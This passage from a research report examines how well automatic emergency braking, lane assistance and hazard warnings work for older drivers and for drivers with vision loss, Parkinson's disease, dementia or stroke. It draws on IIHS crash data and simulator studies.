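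A percentage also doesn't show how many crashes there were to prevent. Among drivers aged 75 and over, there were 89 striking cars for every 100 struck from behind without emergency braking, and 51 with it. For drivers aged 35 to 54, the number fell from 66 to 29. The oldest drivers gained about as much as the middle-aged ones (38 fewer striking cars, against 36) because they had more of these crashes to begin with. The youngest drivers gained the most, with a drop from 174 to 72. This comparison is also unadjusted, and it assumes that getting hit from behind is an equally good measure of driving at every age. Still, it suggests that the smaller percentage reduction is a poor reason for an older driver to go without the system.

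### Why the benefit shrinks

Older drivers seem unlikely to be switching emergency braking off often enough to explain their smaller benefit. The PARTS data record which cars had the system but not whether it was on. If it worked equally well for everyone who left it on, and every driver under 25 did so, about a third of drivers aged 75 and over would need to have it off to bring the benefit down from 52.3% to 35.3%. IIHS's checks at service desks found that few drivers switch front crash prevention off and that age made no significant difference, although IIHS didn't look at drivers over 75 separately.

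Older hardware doesn't explain the 17-point gap either. IIHS's *'Retirement vehicles' raise the risk of crash fatalities for older drivers* (2021) reports that older people tend to drive outdated cars that lack important safety features. In the 2025 analysis, emergency braking prevented 46% of these crashes in cars from 2015–2017 and 52% in cars from 2021–2023. Even if every older driver had one of the earliest systems and every young driver one of the latest, that would account for only about 6 of the 17 points. The bigger problem with outdated cars is that many older drivers don't have emergency braking at all. PARTS only counts cars from 2015 onwards, so those drivers are largely missing from its figures.

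Vehicle weight probably explains at most a small part of the gap between older and younger drivers. PARTS found that emergency braking is about 4% more effective for each 1,000-pound reduction in vehicle weight, so older drivers' cars would have to be thousands of pounds heavier than young drivers' cars to account for the gap.

Differences in where and when people drive are harder to rule out. Quasi-induced exposure allows for how much people drive, but PARTS found that the system's benefits were smaller at junctions, on curves, in bad weather, in the dark and on roads with speed limits under 35 mph. If older people do more of their driving on slow local streets, that would lower their figure, but many of them avoid driving at night or in the rain, which should raise it. The 2025 study looked at each of these factors separately, so it can't show how much of the age difference would remain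 if old and young drivers used the same roads.

In the 2026 study, age still mattered after the regression controlled for junctions, curves, light and weather. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the regression included only striking cars, so part of the age effect comes from older drivers' cars having the system more often, not from how well it works. The regression also left out speed limits.

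PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often meet situations that emergency braking handles badly, such as another car changing lanes into the space just ahead, which leaves the system very little time to detect the car and brake. This fits with the simulator result that older drivers tend to keep a safe distance from the car in front, since other cars can more easily move into a longer gap. Drivers who keep a long gap would also have fewer of the simple crashes that emergency braking prevents best, so a larger share of their remaining crashes would be hard for it to prevent.

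PARTS calls the idea speculative because it didn't look at what the struck cars were doing before the crash. It could probably check, because police reports have a field for each vehicle's manoeuvre, and for the 2025 study PARTS built a file of 1.8 million records that pairs the two vehicles in each crash. If the idea is right, struck cars that had just changed lanes should be more common in the crashes of older drivers whose cars have emergency braking.

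Slower reactions could also contribute, although PARTS didn't test this. Every car in the data with emergency braking also had forward collision warning, so the 49% is the combined effect of both. The system also adds force when a driver brakes gently, but this doesn't help a driver who hasn't reached the pedal. Someone who takes twice as long to respond to the alert would therefore benefit less from the warning and the extra force, and would rely more on the automatic braking.

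Illness can't fully explain the smaller benefit for older drivers, because the unadjusted benefit starts to shrink at 35, when few people have cataracts or dementia. The gradual decline looks more like a change in how people drive, perhaps with slower reactions adding to it later in life. PARTS has no medical data to settle this. Its figure for drivers aged 75 and over averages people who drive as well as ever with people who should probably have stopped, and emergency braking may work very differently for the two groups.

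### Pedestrians and lanes

In the January 2025 study, pedestrian braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only 9% (confidence interval 3% to 14%). Neither that study nor the injury analysis found any difference by driver age.

The 2026 study found that driver age was statistically significant among 7,447 such crashes. But the share of cars with pedestrian braking mostly rose with age in the same way among struck cars as among cars that hit someone, so PARTS concluded that there was little evidence of a real difference in performance. The exception was drivers aged 65 to 74. For them, 25.6% of the cars that hit someone had the system, compared with 36.7% of struck cars. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.59, which would make the system more effective for them than for any other age group. At 75 and over, the ratio was 0.78, the highest of any group.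 There is no obvious reason why the system would work best at 70 and worst at 80. The two groups had only 835 and 561 crashes, so chance could explain much of the contrast. PARTS says the result for drivers aged 65 to 74 may reflect the small sample or another factor it didn't measure.

Lane assistance also has a small effect. In the January 2025 study, lane departure warning alone didn't significantly reduce crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars that also had lane keeping assistance had 5% fewer of these crashes, and cars with all three features, including lane centering, had 4% fewer. For those crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9% and 11%. These figures are weak evidence about partial automation, because PARTS couldn't tell whether a car's lane centering was part of such a system or whether it was running.

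PARTS found no age difference for lane assistance in 2025, but the 2026 study found that people aged 65 and over were overrepresented among drivers of equipped cars that left the road. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study used a stricter test of statistical significance. The 2026 study applied the ordinary 5% threshold to 78,607 crashes, and in a sample that large even a modest difference can be significant.

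For lane assistance, the shares in the 2026 study give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.67 for drivers aged 65 and over and 0.57 to 0.60 for younger drivers. This suggests that older drivers benefit less, as with braking, but the overall benefit of braking was large. For lane assistance, the 2025 counts give an unadjusted ratio of 0.60 across all ages, but the benefit was only 4% after PARTS adjusted for other differences, so the smaller benefit for older drivers could easily be zero.

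The comparison with struck cars is also less convincing here. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits, while rear-end crashes are more common in traffic. An older person in the country could drive a lot on empty roads and rarely be hit from behind.

Some evidence suggests that lane keeping assistance is more effective at preventing the most severe crashes. Using data on fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, NHTSA estimated that models with the system were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash (confidence interval 2% to 42%). NHTSA did not break the estimate down by driver age.

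### The crashes that current systems mostly miss

Emergency braking mainly deals with vehicles ahead in the same lane, but older drivers typically crash at junctions, often while turning left across traffic. These crashes are especially dangerous for them. IIHS reports that drivers aged 75 and over are about four times as likely as middle-aged drivers to die if they are in a side-impact crash, and about three times as likely in a frontal one.

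Some newer systems are designed to prevent crashes at junctions. When the driver signals a left turn, left turn assist uses a camera and other sensors to detect oncoming vehicles, and it warns the driver not to go if a collision seems likely. In more advanced versions, cars would broadcast their position, speed and path to each other, so the system could warn the driver about a car hidden behind a hill or one approaching the junction from the side.

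*Safety potential of crash avoidance features, improved headlights, and V2V-enhanced technologies*, an IIHS paper, sorted US crashes from 2016 to 2019 by type to estimate how many these systems could affect. It compared drivers aged 70 and over with those aged 35 to 54. IIHS's *Intersection assistance tech shows big promise for older drivers* (2022) reports that intersection aids were potentially relevant to 32% of older drivers' crashes, 38% of their injuries and 31% of their deaths. The aids were potentially relevant to just over a fifth of middle-aged drivers' crashes. Conventional features such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention applied to a larger share of crashes among middle-aged drivers than among older ones.

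These percentages are upper limits. Aimee Cox, who wrote the study, said in comments published by Collision Repair Mag that the aim was to see how many crashes the technologies could address "if all drivers used them and these technologies were completely effective". Neither condition is realistic. If intersection aids prevented 35% of the crashes they are meant for, as emergency braking does for drivers aged 75 and over, they would prevent about 13% of older drivers' injuries rather than 38%.

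Left turn assist might not do even that well. It only warns, so the driver still has to understand the alert and stop in time. It also doesn't check for oncoming traffic unless the driver has remembered to signal. The version that depends on communication between cars would also do little until most other cars had it.

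## Do hazard warnings help drivers with impaired vision?

In driving simulators, early warnings help people with impaired vision brake sooner for pedestrians and hit far fewer of them. There is almost no evidence from real roads. Most of the experiments come from one laboratory, Alex Bowers's at the Schepens Eye Research Institute in Boston.

### What each kind of vision loss hides

Central vision loss makes it harder for people to see whatever they look at directly. It usually comes from disease of the macula, the centre of the retina, and it lowers acuity and contrast sensitivity. Some people also have a blind patch in the middle of their view. The damaged area moves with the eyes, so a driver who looks straight at a pedestrian still doesn't see them clearly. These drivers are slow to notice hazards on either side of the road.

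Drivers with impaired vision probably have more trouble noticing a hazard than judging how soon it will arrive. People with macular degeneration, who lose central vision, estimated arrival times about as accurately as people with normal sight, according to HealthDay's *Visually impaired adults can accurately judge arrival time of approaching vehicles*. We would expect their estimates to be worse. As a car approaches, its image on the retina grows, and dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the time to collision. *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration* explains that people detect this growth best in central vision.

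Contrast sensitivity is the ability to tell an object from a background of similar brightness. In Xu and Bowers's study, older drivers with impaired contrast sensitivity had a median score of 1.35 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.95 for drivers with normal vision, so they needed about four times as much contrast to see something (roughly 4.5% instead of 1.1%). Drivers with impaired contrast sensitivity, like those with cataract, can miss someone in dark clothes at night. *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People* found that even among 15 older drivers with healthy eyes, contrast sensitivity was linked to how far away they spotted obstacles on a simulated country road at night.

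Hemianopia is the loss of the same half of the visual field in both eyes. It results from brain damage, most often from a stroke, so the eyes themselves can be healthy. Someone with left hemianopia may read the smallest line on an eye chart but see nothing to the left of the letter they are looking at. Losing a quarter of the field is called quadrantanopia.

### Scanning towards the blind side

Drivers with hemianopia can compensate by scanning, which means repeatedly turning their eyes and head towards the blind side. People with full vision also scan, but they can use movement at the edge of their view to judge when and how far to look. Drivers with hemianopia can't see that movement on their blind side, so they have to remember to look.

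Drivers with hemianopia, who are blind in half of their visual field, often fail to see a pedestrian approaching from well off to their blind side. In *Driving With Hemianopia* (Alberti, Peli and Bowers, 2014), 12 people with complete hemianopia drove in a simulator and pressed the horn whenever they saw a pedestrian. Some pedestrians walked or ran towards the road on a collision course with the car. A pedestrian on such a course stays at nearly the same angle from the car's direction of travel, so a driver can't see one on the blind side without looking far enough to that side.

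When the angle was about 4 degrees, drivers typically missed 9% of these pedestrians on the blind side. At 14 degrees they missed 20%, and took 2.8 seconds to respond to the ones they saw, compared with 1.2 seconds on the seeing side. They either missed or responded too late to stop for half of the blind-side pedestrians at 14 degrees and 4% of those on the seeing side. Many of these failures were late responses, which a timely warning could prevent.

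The participants in this experiment knew they had to look for pedestrians, and one appeared every 15 to 60 seconds. They might scan less on a quiet real road. But only two of the 12 were current drivers, and people who drive every day may have better habits. *Driving With Hemianopia X* (Xu, Baliutaviciute and colleagues, 2022) found that, at junctions, 16 drivers with hemianopic field loss made more and larger scans to the blind side than to the seeing side. They looked at over 80% of the cross traffic on both sides.

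Some people compensate much better than others. According to *Gaze movements and spatial working memory in collision avoidance*, demographic and clinical details don't predict how well people with hemianopia avoid collisions. Those who do well combine effective eye movements with an intact working memory, which presumably helps them keep track of things they can no longer see. Biebl, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, suggest that drivers also need an accurate idea of what they can't see, but say it is still unknown why some compensate better than others.

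The best direct evidence on crashes comes from a study of only 54 people. *Motor Vehicle Collision Involvement among Persons with Hemianopia and Quadrantanopia* (McGwin, Wood and colleagues, 2016) compared the police records of 27 licensed Alabama drivers who had one of these conditions with those of 27 drivers of similar age who had full visual fields. The drivers with field loss caused 12 crashes in about 1.5 million miles, and the others caused 10 in 3.7 million.

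After adjustment for sex, the rate of at-fault crashes per mile was 2.64 times as high with field loss as without it. The confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 6.80, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. The difference per year of driving was similar but not statistically significant. The mileage figures are rough because the researchers asked people how much they currently drove and assumed this had stayed the same for years. The study included only people who had returned to driving after their brain injury, so some of those who compensated worst for their field loss had probably already stopped driving.

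The wider evidence on vision and crashes is also mixed. *The impact of visual impairment on road safety* (Shields, Elliot and Reid), a review for the British transport department completed in 2020, found a clear link with crashes only for cataract, and limited evidence for poor contrast sensitivity, field loss and macular degeneration. *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment* (Wood, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that impaired vision makes drivers worse at detecting hazards, and attributes the mixed crash results to drivers compensating for their impairment.

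### A seat that vibrates on the side of the danger

Xu, Kölsch and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of a warning for these drivers, in *Directional Vibro-Tactile Hazard Warnings for Drivers with Vision Impairments*. They put three small motors in each side of a seat cushion. When a pedestrian became a danger, the motors on the pedestrian's side vibrated for half a second.

The participants were 11 people with central vision loss, 12 with field loss on the same side in both eyes (mostly complete hemianopia) and 11 with normal vision. Their median ages were 60, 52 and 60, respectively. Only four of those with central loss and one with field loss still drove, although all had driven before.

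Each person drove four city routes of 10 to 12 minutes, two with the device and two without. The speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). On each route, ten pedestrians stepped out from behind buildings and crossed quickly, at 2.5 metres a second, timed so that the car would hit them unless the driver braked. Two others walked towards the road but stopped before reaching the car's lane.

Xu and colleagues based the warning on how hard the driver would need to brake. The calculation gives the driver 1.885 seconds to respond, then asks what deceleration would keep the car from reaching the crossing point before the pedestrian had left it:

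required braking = 2 × (speed × t − distance) ÷ (t − 1.885)²

Here t is the number of seconds until the pedestrian is clear of the car's path, and distance is how far the car is from the crossing point. The seat vibrated if the result was above 3 m/s², less than half the deceleration of an emergency stop.

Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h, 37 metres from the crossing point, and the pedestrian will be clear in 4 seconds. At a steady speed the car would travel 44.4 metres in that time, 7.4 metres too far. A driver who takes 1.885 seconds to respond would have to brake at about 3.3 m/s² to avoid this, so the seat vibrates as a warning. If the driver had already slowed to 35 km/h, braking at 0.8 m/s² would be enough and there would be no warning.

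These are the results:

| Drivers | Time to brake, without and with warnings | Collisions, without and with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Central vision loss | 2.58 s → 2.04 s | 11% → 0% |
| Field loss, all hazards | 2.37 s → 2.07 s | 16% → 0.8% |
| Field loss, blind side only | 2.85 s → 2.28 s | 30% → 1.7% |
| Field loss, seeing side only | 1.96 s → 1.86 s | 1.7% → 0% |
| Normal vision | 1.80 s → 1.70 s | 0.4% without warnings |

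People with central loss braked 0.54 seconds sooner with the device, which shortens the stopping distance by 6 metres at 40 km/h. People with field loss braked 0.30 seconds sooner on average, a gain not significantly different from the 0.10 seconds in people with normal vision (p = 0.12). But they braked 0.57 seconds sooner for hazards on their blind side, a significantly larger gain than on their seeing side.

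With warnings, blind-side collisions fell from 30% to 1.7%, equivalent to a fall from about 36 to 2 in every 120 crossings. Such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the data came from only 12 drivers, so a few who scanned badly could account for many of the 36 collisions, and the average benefit for drivers with hemianopia could be quite different.

The two groups with impaired vision seem to have used the vibration differently. After a warning, people with field loss more often looked at the pedestrian before braking, while people with central loss more often braked first, probably because looking didn't help them much. Braking first is a good response to a correct warning, but it would make false alarms dangerous, because a driver who can't check whether the danger is real may brake hard with another car close behind.

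People with normal vision gained little because they had usually seen the pedestrian already. The seat still vibrated for them in 70% of crossings, which is a good reason to make the warning threshold adjustable.

### How early, and in what form?

Xu and colleagues believe that people with hemianopia used the side of the vibration to tell where to look. Their data can't confirm this, because everyone received directional warnings. A driver with left hemianopia who feels any vibration and sees no danger ahead or to the right might work out that they should look left. People with field loss also looked at blind-side pedestrians only 0.18 seconds sooner with warnings, a difference that could be due to chance.

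A 2024 experiment by Xu and Bowers compared hazard warnings in 17 drivers aged 70 to 84 with impaired contrast sensitivity and 17 aged 68 to 73 with normal vision. Each person drove six times. A visual warning came with a sound, a vibration on the side of the hazard, or a vibration with no direction, and each combination came either 3.5 or 2 seconds before a potential collision.

The drivers with impaired contrast sensitivity had a collision rate of 0.7% with early warnings and 11% with late ones. After late warnings, they took 0.7 seconds longer to brake than drivers with normal vision. All 17 preferred the early warnings.

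Comparing 0.7% with 11% probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The collision rate with late warnings was only 1.2% across both groups, so the 11% seems to count only crossings in which a warning went off. A late warning goes off only if the driver still hasn't dealt with the hazard 2 seconds before impact, which happened in 12% of crossings. Early warnings went off in 43%, including many crossings that the driver would have handled alone. The experiment also had no drives without warnings, so it can't show how much either kind of warning helped.

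With late warnings, drivers with impaired contrast sensitivity had the lowest collision rate with the non-directional vibration (4%), compared with 12% with the sound and 15.2% with the directional vibration. Drivers may not have time to work out which side the signal is on in the 2 seconds they have left. These rates come from few warnings, though, and people with hemianopia could respond differently.

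Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Effects of Assistance Systems for Visually Impaired Drivers*, compared spoken warnings with automatic braking by giving sighted people artificial tunnel vision. A mask covered the simulator screen except for a window 8 degrees wide, which moved with the driver's gaze. The abstract by Liu and colleagues gives the number of drivers as 66, although the full paper mentions 80 recruits. Different groups had no help, a spoken warning about 2.8 seconds before collision, a spoken warning 4 seconds before, or automatic braking at about 0.8 seconds. The shares of hazards that ended in an accident in the first of two drives were:

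| Hazard | No help | Late voice | Early voice | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turning across the driver's path | 56% | 44% | 31% | 58% |
| Something from the right | 70% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Something from the left | 71% | 51% | 37% | 54% |

The second drive showed a similar pattern. The early voice warning worked better than the late one for all three kinds of hazard. Automatic braking prevented every accident with hazards from the right but did not reduce accidents with turning cars. One reason may be that 0.8 seconds is too late to start braking from 50 km/h but early enough from 30 km/h. Accident counts also don't show whether late braking made a collision less severe.

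Even when the voice warning came early, drivers typically found the hazard about 2 seconds after it began. They spent some of that time listening to a sentence such as "Please note the right direction", so a vibration or a short tone would probably be quicker.

Simulating vision loss makes it easier to recruit participants and gives them all the same impairment, but it is a poor guide to how much warnings help patients. Someone who has had tunnel vision for ten years has learned eye movements that a volunteer can't learn in 40 minutes. The volunteers also only had to work the pedals because the simulated car steered itself, and scanning is harder while steering through traffic.

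### A device that turns the driver's head

With all these warnings, the driver still has to look in the right direction. Liu, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Hanger Reflex Based Driving Assistance for Drivers with Peripheral Visual Field Defects*, tested a headset that turns the driver's head towards the danger. It uses the hanger reflex, an involuntary turn of the head caused by pressure on particular points. Inflating airbags at the front left and back right turns the head to the right, and inflating the opposite pair turns it to the left.

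The participants were 15 sighted people aged 22 to 25, wearing a mask that limited their vision to 12 degrees. They drove two laps of a simulated course, one with the headset on and one with it off. When on, the headset turned their heads by about 7 degrees on average, and they looked at the dangerous pedestrian for longer. They hit the pedestrian in 11 of 30 crossings with the headset off and 5 of 30 with it on, but with so few crossings the difference could be chance (p = 0.086).

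Most participants (73%) thought the device was useful for safety, but 80% felt some discomfort and 47% said it interfered with their driving. One participant said, "My face moved regardless of my own intention."

A wrong cue from this headset could also do more harm than a wrong vibration. A driver with tunnel vision who is looking left can't see what is happening on the right, so if the headset turned their head the wrong way, they could miss the real hazard. This couldn't happen in the crossings Liu and colleagues tested, because the simulator's data already identified the pedestrian who was going to cross. They didn't compare the headset with a vibrating seat, so there is no evidence that forcing a driver's head to turn works better than a simple signal.

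A gentler option is a sound that reminds drivers to scan as they approach a junction, whether or not there is a hazard. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study suggesting that these reminders can make people with hemianopia scan their blind side more. The reminders support the driver's own scanning habit and don't depend on sensors detecting a pedestrian.

### If an expected warning doesn't come

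Many drivers with impaired vision already use driver assistance systems. For *Driving Difficulties and Preferences of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems by Older Drivers*, Xu, Hutton and colleagues (2023) conducted telephone interviews with 58 drivers with central vision loss (average age 71) and 68 without it (average age 72). Those with central vision loss used more of the advanced systems (p = 0.02).

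The surveyed drivers particularly wanted help with road users in the blind spot, glare, unexpected pedestrians and unfamiliar areas, and they preferred systems that both inform the driver and intervene. This preference is sensible because late braking or a late warning often failed when used alone. The survey doesn't show whether the systems made the drivers safer or less watchful.

None of the simulator experiments tested what happens when drivers have learned to expect a warning and it doesn't come. The simulator tracked every pedestrian's position, so no dangerous one went undetected. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sounds that came at the wrong time or without a hazard, but its participants watched short dashcam clips instead of driving.

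The experiments were also too short to show whether people scan less as they get used to warnings. In the vibrating-seat study, each person used the device for less than half an hour. The one slight sign of a change was that people with field loss took 0.17 seconds longer to look at pedestrians on their seeing side when warnings were on, though they didn't brake any later. They may have been waiting for the seat to vibrate or looking more towards the blind side. The difference may also be due to chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero.

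Half-hour drives could still provide some evidence about reliance, because some people drove with the device first and others drove without it first. If warnings weaken scanning even briefly, people who had just used the device should do worse in their unassisted drives than people who hadn't yet tried it. A stronger test would let drivers use warnings for several weeks, then omit the warning for one pedestrian on their blind side.

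The vibrating-seat results give a rough idea of how many misses would cancel out the benefit. Drivers with field loss hit 30% of blind-side pedestrians without warnings and 1.7% with them. If these drivers came to depend on the seat so completely that they hit every blind-side pedestrian it missed, the seat would still reduce collisions as long as it missed fewer than about 29% of them. For drivers with central loss, who hit 11% without warnings, the limit would be 11%.

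Few drivers would stop looking altogether, so the real limits for pedestrians are probably higher. But a driver who scanned less because of a pedestrian warning could also miss cyclists and cars. Real sensors also have to work in rain, darkness and crowded streets. The 9% reduction that PARTS found for pedestrian braking is a reason to doubt that a warning in a real car would work as well as one in a simulator, though it doesn't show how often the sensors missed someone.

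## Do the systems help drivers with Parkinson's disease, dementia, stroke or hearing loss?

Adaptive cruise control helps people with mild Parkinson's disease keep to a suitable speed on the highway, according to road tests in an ordinary Toyota. There are only a few small studies of drivers with dementia, and the evidence that driver assistance helps people with stroke or hearing loss is mostly indirect.

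Most of the drivers with impaired vision could act on a warning once they had felt or heard it, but drivers with the conditions in this section can't always do so. A driver with Parkinson's may understand the warning but move too slowly, and a driver with dementia may not know what it means.

### Parkinson's disease and advice at junctions

People with Parkinson's do badly in driving tests, but it is unclear whether they crash more on the road. *Does in-vehicle automation help individuals with Parkinson's disease* (Giang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which drivers with Parkinson's had about six times healthy people's odds of failing a road test and 2.6 times their odds of crashing in a simulator. They reported no more real crashes than healthy drivers (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.57 to 1.23).

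Mandy Dotzauer, a psychologist at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, tested whether advice could help older drivers at junctions. Her system projected green, orange or red bars onto a simulator's windscreen to show whether it was safe to cross.

In *Behavioral adaptation of young and older drivers to an intersection crossing advisory* (2014), Dotzauer, de Waard and colleagues first tested a system that advises drivers on crossing intersections with healthy people. They randomly assigned 18 drivers aged 65 to 82 and 18 aged 20 to 25 to drive with or without the system in eight sessions over two months. Those with the system drove faster, got through intersections more quickly and stopped less often. They made more crossings in which the time to collision with crossing traffic was dangerously short, but they had fewer crashes.

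*Intersection assistance* (2013) also found that the older drivers paid more attention to the centre of the road when they had the system, and the University of Groningen's *Driver assistance can help older drivers* (2015) reports that they spent less time looking left and right.

Drivers took more risks but crashed less, which may be because the system kept them out of the shortest gaps. Suppose a driver needs 5 seconds to clear a junction and usually waits for a gap of about 9 seconds, but sometimes mistakes a 4-second gap for a long one. If the bar turns green for any gap of at least 7 seconds, the driver will start to accept 7-second gaps, with 2 seconds to spare instead of 4, but will stop pulling out into the 4-second gaps that end in a crash. This only works if the system is right. The simulator had the position of every car, but a real sensor might miss a motorcycle, and a driver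 who has stopped looking left won't see it either.

The same green bar would be dangerous for a driver who needs 7 seconds to clear the junction. Drivers with Parkinson's tend to hesitate before a turn, so a system that judges gaps for them would have to allow for their slow start.

Dotzauer, De Waard and colleagues (2013), in *Longer-term exposure to an intersection assistant*, compared nine drivers with Parkinson's and nine healthy older drivers over 12 simulator sessions in a month, ten of them with the system. Drivers got through junctions faster and stopped less often as the month went on. Those with Parkinson's left larger safety margins but crashed more than the healthy drivers. All nine drivers with Parkinson's used the system, so practice in the simulator could explain why they became less hesitant, and the experiment can't show whether the system prevented any crashes among them.

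The display also advised drivers on speed and following distance. The speedometer turned amber when a driver was more than 10% over the limit and red above 15%, and a symbol lit up when the gap to the car in front fell below 2 seconds. In *Longer-term effects of ADAS use on speed and headway control in drivers*, Dotzauer, Caljouw and colleagues (2015) removed the system for one session halfway through the study. On roads with a 50 km/h limit, the drivers with Parkinson's sped up without the system and slowed down when it came back, while the healthy drivers' average speed hardly changed.

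This suggests that the drivers with Parkinson's were using the speed advice. Neither group seems to have paid much attention to the distance advice. The shortest gaps averaged 1.5 seconds for drivers with Parkinson's and 1.1 seconds for those without it. Both were short enough to light the symbol, and removing the system made no difference to them.

Dotzauer and colleagues point out that, with nine people in each group, a few good or bad days could have produced the change in speed. The healthy drivers' data came from the earlier experiment, so these studies don't independently confirm each other.

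Dotzauer concluded that information alone isn't enough for people with Parkinson's. They have trouble stopping a movement once they have started it, and may not ease off the accelerator in time even when they know they should. She suggested systems that brake automatically, or that stop the car from accelerating past the speed limit.

### A production car on real roads

Sherrilene Classen's group at the University of Florida tested the driver assistance systems in a 2019 Toyota Camry. Giang and colleagues report interim results for 45 drivers with Parkinson's. Each drove half of a 26.5-mile route with the systems on and half with them off, in random order. A driver rehabilitation specialist sat beside them with a spare brake pedal and counted their errors.

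The car had lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance and blind spot monitoring on both types of road. Adaptive cruise control ran only on the highway. These are the average errors per driver:

| Error | Highway, systems off → on | Suburbs, systems off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | 0.98 → 0.24 | 2.00 → 1.87 |
| Too fast | 0.09 → 0.02 | 1.80 → 1.98 |
| Leaving the lane towards oncoming traffic | 0.42 → 0.58 | 1.16 → 1.11 |
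| Leaving the lane on the other side | 1.13 → 0.76 | 1.58 → 2.04 |
| Signalling | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| All errors | 2.8 → 1.7 | 6.8 → 7.2 |

About two-thirds of the improvement on the highway came from drivers no longer going too slowly, which cruise control should prevent. But the specialist chose the speed and switched the system on, so the trial doesn't show whether a driver with Parkinson's can work the controls or tell when to use them. The specialist also counted errors knowing which systems were on, and this could have affected the counts.

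In the suburbs, where drivers had only the lane and blind spot systems, their driving did not improve. They left the lane on the side away from oncoming traffic slightly more often with the systems on. Giang and colleagues wonder whether the drivers were relying on the car too much, but the numbers varied so widely between drivers that the increase could easily be due to chance.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Automated Vehicle Technologies for Drivers With Parkinson's* (Classen, Giang and colleagues, 2024) reports the full trial of 107 drivers. As in the interim results, drivers made fewer errors with the systems on, but the finding about memory changed. Among the 45 drivers in the interim results, those with poorer memory made more errors when the systems were off (correlation −0.38), and the link was weaker and not significant when they were on (−0.26), though the two correlations are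 too close to treat as different in a group that small. In the full trial, drivers with poorer memory made more errors when the systems were on, while those with slower movement and weaker planning and spatial skills made more errors when the systems were off. The systems may therefore compensate better for slow movement than for poor memory.

The trial can't show much about drivers with more severe Parkinson's. Of the first 45 drivers, 43 had a mild form, and all drove while their medication was working. The researchers excluded people with dementia, severe sleep problems or unpredictable changes in movement. They also didn't compare driving with and without automatic emergency braking, which is probably the most useful system for someone who is slow to move their foot to the brake.

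### Alerts for a body that stops cooperating

Drivers with Parkinson's might want a car that can detect when their medication wears off during a trip. In *PANDA*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that uses eye, steering and pedal sensors to check for irregular driving. Its alerts could show whether the hands, feet or eyes needed attention. All five people with Parkinson's who tried it in a simulator found it very useful, but this was their opinion, not a measured improvement in their driving.

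They agreed that an alarm sound alone wasn't enough. "An alarm without specific instructions leaves me unsure of what action to take," one of them said. They preferred a voice that told them what to do and why, but another driver pointed out that a long message at high speed could use up the time they had to act.

Nearly all the people with Parkinson's who helped design the system ruled out vibration for the same reason, so Wen and colleagues didn't test it. Their objection is weak evidence against vibration. A seat that vibrated on the side of the hazard helped people with vision loss in a simulator, and some drivers with Parkinson's might change their minds after trying one.

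An alert can also reveal the illness to passengers. One driver said it would be humiliating if a boss or friend heard an alert, and another expected them to start family arguments. The prototype let drivers turn the alerts off, which protects their privacy but leaves them without help.

The driver who feared embarrassment also said that he often realises halfway through pressing a pedal that he hasn't pressed it as far as he meant to, and has to press again. A car that adds the missing force would help him, but an alert would not, because he already knows that he needs to brake harder.

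### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable loss of memory or thinking in someone who can still live independently. *Study protocol for "In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition"* reports that 15% to 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have it, and that a third of those with the condition will develop dementia within five years. In a simulator study that Falkenstein and colleagues describe, people with mild cognitive impairment made twice as many driving errors as healthy people and had particular trouble staying in lane and turning left.

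Lane departure warning and left turn assist are aimed at these errors. But a driver has to learn what each warning means and remember that meaning when the warning next sounds, perhaps weeks later.

The evidence on learning and memory is indirect. *Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairments Show Less Driving Errors* found that people with mild cognitive impairment improved after several simulator training sessions but didn't keep the improvement long term. They were practising driving, which they had done for decades. A collision warning that goes off a few times a year gives a driver much less practice.

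*Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia*, a review, found little research on whether driver assistance helps people with dementia. It cites a 2016 study in which drivers with dementia handled junctions less well when they used a navigation device.

Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups*, tested how well people took over from a simulated car that drove itself at Level 3. Each driver received four requests to take over in ten minutes. Seven people with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia did about as well as ten healthy people and ten who felt their thinking was getting worse.

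This is only slightly reassuring. A comparison of seven people with ten can reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one in which the average impaired driver is slower than 93% of the healthy ones. Drivers who get four requests in ten minutes also have little time to forget what a request means.

None of these studies put drivers with dementia in a production car. The Florida trial comes closest, because 19 of its first 45 drivers scored in the range that suggests mild cognitive impairment. Cruise control seemed to help them avoid driving too slowly on the highway, while the warnings had little effect on their errors. According to the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen, Dotzauer's project also planned to test people with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. However, her papers on junctions and speed don't include such a group.

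*Can Automated Vehicles Be Useful to Persons Living With Dementia* reports the views of people who care for someone with dementia. These views help show what families would accept, but they aren't evidence that a system is safe.

### Stroke

Apart from the experiments on visual field loss, a search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no trial in a production car or a simulator of driver assistance for people whose stroke affected their movement or thinking. Research on driving after a stroke focuses more on testing and retraining people.

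Studies of stroke survivors give some idea of who might need help. *Bundled assessment to replace on-road test on driving function in stroke patients* reports that stroke survivors are more likely to crash than the average driver, and that slower braking may contribute. But in *Assessing Cognitive Ability and Simulator-Based Driving Performance in Poststroke Adults*, survivors who still had a licence started to brake about as quickly as other drivers (1.07 seconds against 1.08). They also kept nearly twice the headway, perhaps as a precaution.

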